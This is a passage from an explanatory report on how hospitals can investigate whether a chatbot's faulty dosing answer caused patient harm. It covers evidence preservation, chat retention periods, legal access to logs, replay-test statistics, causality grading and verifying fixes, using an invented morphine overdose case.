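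The shared intake body is the best of the three options for routine use because it can compare hospitals and products without exposing clinicians' names. Until developers agree to respond to its reports, hospitals should also report to them directly. Compulsory access to logs is better reserved for deaths, repeated serious injuries and developers that ignore reports, and each request should specify a conversation or fault.

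## Tracing a harm to the model's behaviour

Investigators who have the conversation and the patient's chart must still decide whether the chatbot's answer caused the injury. To conclude that it did, they need to find that the model gave a faulty answer, that the clinician relied on it, and that the patient would not otherwise have been harmed. Evidence of a faulty answer can disappear within days, so they should look for it first.

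### Evidence to preserve

| Evidence | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, with earlier messages | Whether the answer was faulty, and whether something earlier steered it |
| Exact time and time zone | Whether the answer came before the prescription, and which version was running |
| Product and account type | Which features, hidden instructions and retention rules applied |
| Model name and version | Which model to test |
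| Settings | Whether web search, longer "thinking" or custom instructions were on |
| Memory | Whether details from older chats could have influenced the answer |
| Attached files | Whether the model had a test result or guideline to work from |
| Search results | Whether the error came from a web page |

A screenshot usually captures only the first of these, and only the part that fits on the screen. It is also easy to edit. The data file that the user can request from the developer is a better record. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that an export can take seven days to arrive and the download link expires after 24 hours. The file contains the user's whole chat history, including private conversations and perhaps other patients' details, so the doctor should extract the relevant conversation in front of the investigator and keep the rest.

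The investigator can then compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since collection, but not that it was complete or genuine before then. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) used hashes this way in a simulated criminal investigation, and also found traces of deleted chats on a Windows computer. Searching a computer for deleted chats needs the owner's permission or a warrant, and few hospitals would attempt it for a patient who recovered.

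The doctor should not go back to the conversation to ask why the chatbot left out the dose reduction. The reply would be newly generated text, possibly from a different model, not a record of how the chatbot produced the first answer.

### How long the records last

The following retention periods apply to personal accounts in late 2026 and come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

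| Product | Kind of chat | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved | Until the user deletes it |
| ChatGPT | Deleted | Up to 30 days, with no way for the user to restore it |
| ChatGPT | Temporary | Up to 30 days |
| Claude | Deleted | Up to 30 days |
| Claude | Flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Claude | Rated with thumbs up or down | 5 years for data associated with the rating |
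| Gemini | Saved | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Gemini | Temporary | 72 hours, unless the user sends feedback |
| Gemini | Seen by a human reviewer | Up to 3 years, disconnected from the account |

Companies can keep chats for longer if the law requires it, but the doctor may still be unable to access a copy on the company's servers. OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ* says users can't reopen an unsaved temporary chat from their history after leaving it. Google keeps reviewed chats after a doctor deletes them, but no longer links them to the doctor's account.

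Hospitals can accidentally destroy evidence when they respond to an incident by moving staff from personal accounts to a licensed ChatGPT workspace. A doctor whose personal workspace disappears in the move may be unable to export the conversation afterwards, so the doctor should export it first.

### Who can obtain them

If the doctor used a personal account, the simplest way to get the chat is to ask the doctor for it. If the hospital pays for the workspace, its administrators may be able to supply the chat.

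In a lawsuit, the patient's lawyers can ask the doctor for the conversation. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that parties to a US civil case must produce relevant electronic records under their control. It adds that the federal Stored Communications Act may bar the chatbot's provider from disclosing users' communications in response to a civil subpoena. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil requests only through a California court or, for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, through its Irish company. Lawyers must identify the account, for example by email address, and OpenAI may object if they have not first tried to get the data from the other party.

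Courts have begun to rule on requests for chat logs. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records, Ruling AI Logs Are Protected* (2026) describes a New York case in which a judge blocked a subpoena because the user's chats were preparation for litigation. That reasoning would not cover a dosing question asked during a night shift, but it might cover a later chat about how to defend the mistake. In a copyright case, a federal court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified chat logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Such logs could show how often a fault occurs, but would be of little use for finding one doctor's conversation.

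Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US government agencies can obtain the content of chats with a warrant or its equivalent. They can also ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, then for another 90, while they get the warrant. A private hospital can't use that procedure, so it should ask the doctor on the first day not to delete anything.

### Models that change or disappear

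A complete conversation shows what the model answered, but an investigator who wants to know how often it gives that answer needs the same model, and it may have gone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several changes in 2026 that a doctor could easily have missed:

- On 10 January, OpenAI unintentionally shortened the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2. It restored the setting on 4 February.
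- On 11 March, it removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT. Old conversations with them now continue on newer models.
- On 16 March, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant without changing the name.
- From 18 March, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking could get answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that did not appear in the menu of models.

A doctor who chose Extended thinking on 20 January and reported the model and setting correctly would still have misdescribed what produced the answer. OpenAI accepts in *What to expect when models change* that even subtle changes in responses may affect people's workflows.

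Such changes can be large. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites research in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions.

Some retired models remain available through the API, which programmers use to send questions directly to a model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms this for GPT-5.1. But the API does not reproduce ChatGPT's hidden instructions, memory or other features.

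Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, compared ChatGPT with the API by submitting 50 patients' questions three times to each, using nominally the same models. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers averaged 377 words and the API's 268. Clinical content differed much less. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of clinical concepts that two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. Overlap averaged 0.615 between ChatGPT and the API, compared with 0.653 between repeated answers from the same source.

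An API replay is therefore a reasonable substitute for ChatGPT on many medical questions, but a weaker one for investigating omissions. With GPT-5.4, the API's answers added an average of 7.4 clinical concepts that were not in the question, while ChatGPT's added 6.7. If the API gives a warning that ChatGPT tends to leave out, the investigator could underestimate how often ChatGPT omits it.

### The replay test

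In a replay test, the investigator sends the original question to the model many times and counts the faulty answers. If each answer has a probability *p* of containing the fault, the chance that *n* answers all avoid it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the investigator needs that figure to be no more than 5%, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

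| Fault rate per answer | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Someone who repeats the question three times and gets three good answers has learned very little, because a fault that occurs in 10% of answers would be absent from all three 73% of the time.

The same formula gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a test finds no faults. For 100 runs, at 95% confidence, that rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup>, or about 3%. If 10,000 people ask a similar question each month, a 3% fault rate would give about 300 of them a bad answer. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the highest plausible rate for any test that finds no faults.

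When the fault recurs, the share of faulty answers is an estimate of how often it occurs. Thirty faulty answers in 100 would suggest a rate of 30%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* uses the FDA's terms "repeatability", for how closely results agree under the same conditions, and "reproducibility", for how closely they agree under different conditions chosen in advance. A replay of the original question measures repeatability, so each run needs a new conversation with the original settings, files and memory restored as far as possible. A personal account may reach its usage limit partway through 149 runs and switch to a smaller model, which would make the count invalid.

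Before starting, the investigator should decide what counts as a fault and how many runs to do. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop as soon as a bad answer appears, or to count every imperfect answer as a fault. For the morphine question, a fault could be defined as "gives a full converted dose without mentioning a reduction".

Scoring should depend on the answers' clinical meaning, because their wording will vary. *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* asked each of 79 questions five times per platform in fresh browser sessions, and had two experts judge whether the answers would lead a patient to the same understanding. A hospital could adapt this method by asking two pharmacists to score the morphine answers separately, without telling them which version of the question produced each one.

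### Changing one detail at a time

Once the fault recurs, the investigator can look for its cause by changing one detail of the question and repeating the runs. Here are invented results for the morphine question, with 100 runs per version.

| Version | Answers that omit the reduction |
|---|---|
| Original: asks for the "equivalent dose", web search off | 30 |
| Adds that the patient is switching because of itching | 27 |
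| Turns web search on | 12 |
| Asks "what dose should I start with?" | 8 |

The itching makes no clear difference. With 100 runs per version and a rate near 30%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points. The other two changes matter. Asking for an "equivalent" seems to prompt a bare conversion, while asking for a starting dose more often prompts advice to reduce the dose. The hospital could teach staff the better wording at once, and the developer would know which kind of question to work on.

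If the investigator tries 20 versions, about one will probably look different by chance, so any promising result needs a second set of runs. Two changes can also interact. For example, web search might help with one wording but not the other. The investigator would have to test all four combinations to find this out.

Some evidence suggests that a question's wording and access to web search affect a model's answers. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests language models on current Australian clinical policy. In its July experiments, two identical runs of one model agreed on 97.2% of answers. When the researchers paraphrased 15 questions, consistency ranged from 67% to 93% across ten models. These measurements are not strictly comparable because they cover different sets of questions, but they suggest that an investigator who retypes a question from memory may get a different answer because the wording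 has changed. Every model was more accurate with web search turned on, scoring between 84% and 95%.

The content of a wrong answer may point to its cause. Of the 153 wrong answers that *AusClinBench* could classify, 66% gave an outdated Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that appeared in no rule the researchers could find. An investigator who finds the faulty dose in a withdrawn guideline has a better lead than one who can't find a source for it.

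### How consistent medical answers are

Recent studies show that most medical answers stay the same when someone repeats the question, but a substantial minority change. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in early July and again about ten days later. The answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1.

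Xiao and colleagues used the ordinary websites and could verify only the model name on the screen. They did not attribute the differences between the two rounds to chance alone, because the companies could have changed something in between. A hospital that repeats a question a month after an injury cannot rule out such a change either.

Two runs also miss most occasional faults. A fault that occurs in 10% of answers has an 81% chance of appearing in neither run, and the study would then count that question as consistent.

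Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran more repetitions, giving each of 22 OpenAI models the same 45 descriptions of symptoms ten times. They asked whether the person needed emergency care, a routine appointment or no care. The model o4-mini-high gave right advice in some runs and wrong advice in others for 20 of the 45 cases (44%), while GPT-4.5 did so for none. Newer models were not always more consistent. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, GPT-5 scored 0.65 with reasoning turned on, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 with reasoning and 0.93 without.

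A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. Investigators can confirm a consistent mistake more easily than an occasional one.

How much a model's answers vary also depends on the task. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, the two least stable of five models varied most on drug interactions and on whether a drug suited the diagnosis. Both models were stable on simpler rules, such as the correct form or route of a drug. The morphine question combines both kinds of task, so the conversion to 4 mg would probably recur in nearly every run, while the advice to reduce that dose could appear in only some.

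Over longer periods, new versions add to the variation. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers from April 2024 and March 2025 on 12 scenarios. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, and some of the changes moved away from the guidelines. Those models are now old, but the comparison shows why a good answer from a later version does not rule out a bad answer from an earlier one.

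Published averages can't replace rerunning the actual question, because a model that is 94% consistent overall may still split almost evenly between two answers to the question that preceded an injury.

### From a faulty answer to an injury

Drug safety specialists have long had to judge whether a drug harmed a particular patient. The Naranjo scale, from 1981, has ten questions, such as whether the reaction followed the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped taking it, and whether something else could explain it. The total score rates the drug as a definite, probable, possible or doubtful cause. The World Health Organization's system uses similar grades without a score.

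Some of these questions apply well to chatbots. The chatbot's answer has to come before the prescription, other explanations need checking, and earlier reports of the same fault strengthen the case for a causal link. But the comparison with a drug fails in four ways.

- A drug acts on the body, while a chatbot's answer does nothing until a clinician acts on it. Drug scales therefore have no question about reliance.
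- Giving a patient the drug again tests whether it causes the reaction. Replaying a question tests only whether the model repeats the answer. It is also safe, so an investigator can do it hundreds of times.
- A tablet's composition stays nearly constant, while a chatbot can change overnight under the same name.
- If a drug reaction does not return, the drug becomes a less likely cause. A failed replay does not cast the same doubt on a preserved conversation, which already proves that the model gave the answer once.

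For chatbots, it is better to grade each of the three findings separately. "Established" would mean that direct evidence leaves no serious alternative, "probable" that the evidence favours the finding over the alternatives, "possible" that another explanation fits about as well, and "unlikely" that the evidence favours another explanation. A finding would be "unassessable" if the necessary information can never be obtained. The overall grade can be no higher than the lowest of the three, and it can be lower still if several findings are only probable. For example, if each finding is 80% likely given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

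The last finding, that the patient would otherwise have escaped harm, needs a stated comparison, such as with a case where the chatbot gives a good answer or one where the doctor never consults it. A doctor without a chatbot might have done the same conversion in their head and made the same mistake. In that case, a better answer would have prevented the injury, but a ban would not. The developer needs the first comparison to decide whether to correct the model, and the hospital needs the second to decide its policy on chatbots.

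### The morphine case with the full conversation

Suppose the doctor tells the investigator about the chatbot the next day and exports the conversation. It shows that the doctor asked the question at 23:10 and the chatbot answered 4 mg every four hours, without mentioning a dose reduction. The doctor ordered 4 mg at 23:16. The patient received doses at midnight and 04:00, and the nurse found the patient hard to wake at 05:00.

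The conversation establishes that the model gave the answer, and two pharmacists agree that the answer was faulty because it should have mentioned the reduction. The model omitted the reduction in 30 of 100 replay runs, so the fault is common.

The doctor probably relied on the chatbot's answer. The doctor placed the order within six minutes of receiving it, used the same figure, and confirms copying it. The main alternative is that the doctor would have prescribed 4 mg anyway and only wanted confirmation. Hospital records make this less likely, because in both of this doctor's previous recorded opioid switches, the dose was reduced using the ward's conversion table.

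**Would the patient have been harmed anyway?** The dose was too high, and the patient's response to naloxone suggests that an opioid was the cause. The investigator checks for poor kidney function, which can prolong the effect of opioids, and for a sedating antihistamine, which someone might well have given for the itching. The chart shows neither. A dose of 3 mg could still have over-sedated this patient, but it was less likely to. The patient would probably have escaped harm if the chatbot had given a good answer.

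Overall, the chatbot's omission probably contributed to the overdose. If the two probable findings are each 80% likely, their combined probability is 64%. The doctor's failure to check the dose also contributed, and the grade does not divide responsibility between the doctor and the chatbot.

### The same case with only the doctor's memory

Now suppose the investigator first asks six weeks later. The doctor used a temporary chat, thinks it was in ChatGPT, and remembers the figure of 4 mg but doesn't remember a warning. OpenAI has probably deleted its copy of the chat, and the current model may not be the one the doctor used.

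The doctor may have received a warning and missed or forgotten it. A replay can help to weigh that possibility, using Bayes' rule. Suppose 30% of replayed answers omit the reduction. Suppose also that a doctor would prescribe the full dose and remember no warning 90% of the time if there was none, and 20% of the time if there was one. The probability that the answer omitted it is then

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%.

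If the replay found the omission in only 2% of answers, the result would be 8%. Without a record of the conversation, the conclusion therefore depends heavily on the replay, even though the investigator can't be sure it used the right model and wording. The 90% and 20% are also guesses.

| Finding | With the conversation | With memory only |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave the faulty answer | Established | Possible |
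| The doctor relied on it | Probable | Possible |
| The patient would otherwise have escaped harm | Probable | Probable |
| Overall | Probable | Possible |

Reliance drops a grade because there is no longer a time to compare with the order, and after six weeks the doctor may misremember where the figure came from. The last finding is unchanged because it depends mainly on the chart. Even if reliance and avoidable harm were each still 80% likely, the combined probability would be only 42%.

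A case rated "possible" is still worth reporting. The hospital should record the doctor's account, the replay results and the missing evidence, so that someone can reassess the case if similar ones appear.

### When several reports agree

A single report is rarely enough to tell whether the model or the clinician was at fault. Suppose four hospitals independently report the same missed dose reduction in one quarter. The doctors trained in different places and work under different policies, so a local cause is less likely. If all four conversations followed the same model update, the developer also has reason to investigate that update.

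An analyst should first ask how likely four reports in a quarter would be by chance. If the analyst expects an average of 0.5 such reports a quarter, based on past experience, the chance of four or more is about 0.2%. But an analyst watching 1,000 combinations of chatbot and fault, each with that average, would expect about two clusters of this size every quarter by chance. Publicity can also create a cluster by prompting people to report old cases, and two reports may describe the same patient.

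Drug regulators compare the share of reports about one drug that involve a particular harm with the share for all other drugs. They can do this without knowing how many people take the drug, and the same method could work for chatbots. Suppose opioid conversions are the subject of 8 of 40 reports about one chatbot (20%) and 20 of 400 reports about all others (5%), a ratio of four. Regulators often treat a ratio of at least two as a reason to investigate if it is based on three or more reports and supported by a statistical test. However, the ratio may be high only because palliative care doctors, who often convert opioid doses, prefer that chatbot.

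A replay can settle much of this doubt because its result does not depend on who chose to report. The developer can use the cluster of reports to decide what to test, and 149 runs can then show whether the fault is common. Reports graded only "possible" are useful here too. If four doctors each half-remember a missing warning, the developer has good reason to run the test, even if no single account would justify a conclusion.

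### Checking that a correction worked

A developer that says it has fixed the fault should be able to show results from the same test before and after. If the original question produced 30 omissions in 100 runs and the new version produces none in 149, the remaining rate is probably below 2%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 runs without an omission.

A test of the developer's correction should include more than the original question, because the developer could fix the response to that wording and leave the fault in others. It should also cover paraphrases, other pairs of opioids and the versions that did worst in the earlier comparison. The hospital or an intake body could withhold some of these questions from the developer until the correction is finished. They should run the final test in the product that clinicians use, since a correction that works through the API may not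 work as well in ChatGPT.

The test should also look for new harm. A model that has learned to recommend a reduction might do so for a dose that the doctor has already reduced, leaving the patient in pain. Questions where no further reduction is appropriate would reveal this.

The hospital also needs to check its own correction. If it has added a conversion table to its prescribing software, a pharmacist can enter the morphine case as a test patient and see whether the table appears before the order for 4 mg goes through. Over the following months, the hospital can review naloxone use on the wards, although overdoses of this kind may be too rare for a fall in use to be good evidence that the correction worked.

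Both checks apply only to the version of the model that was tested. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 but kept the name, so a clean result from early May would not have covered the model doctors were using in June. The developer should keep the question in its permanent tests and run it before every release, and the hospital should repeat a smaller version of the test whenever the release notes announce a change.
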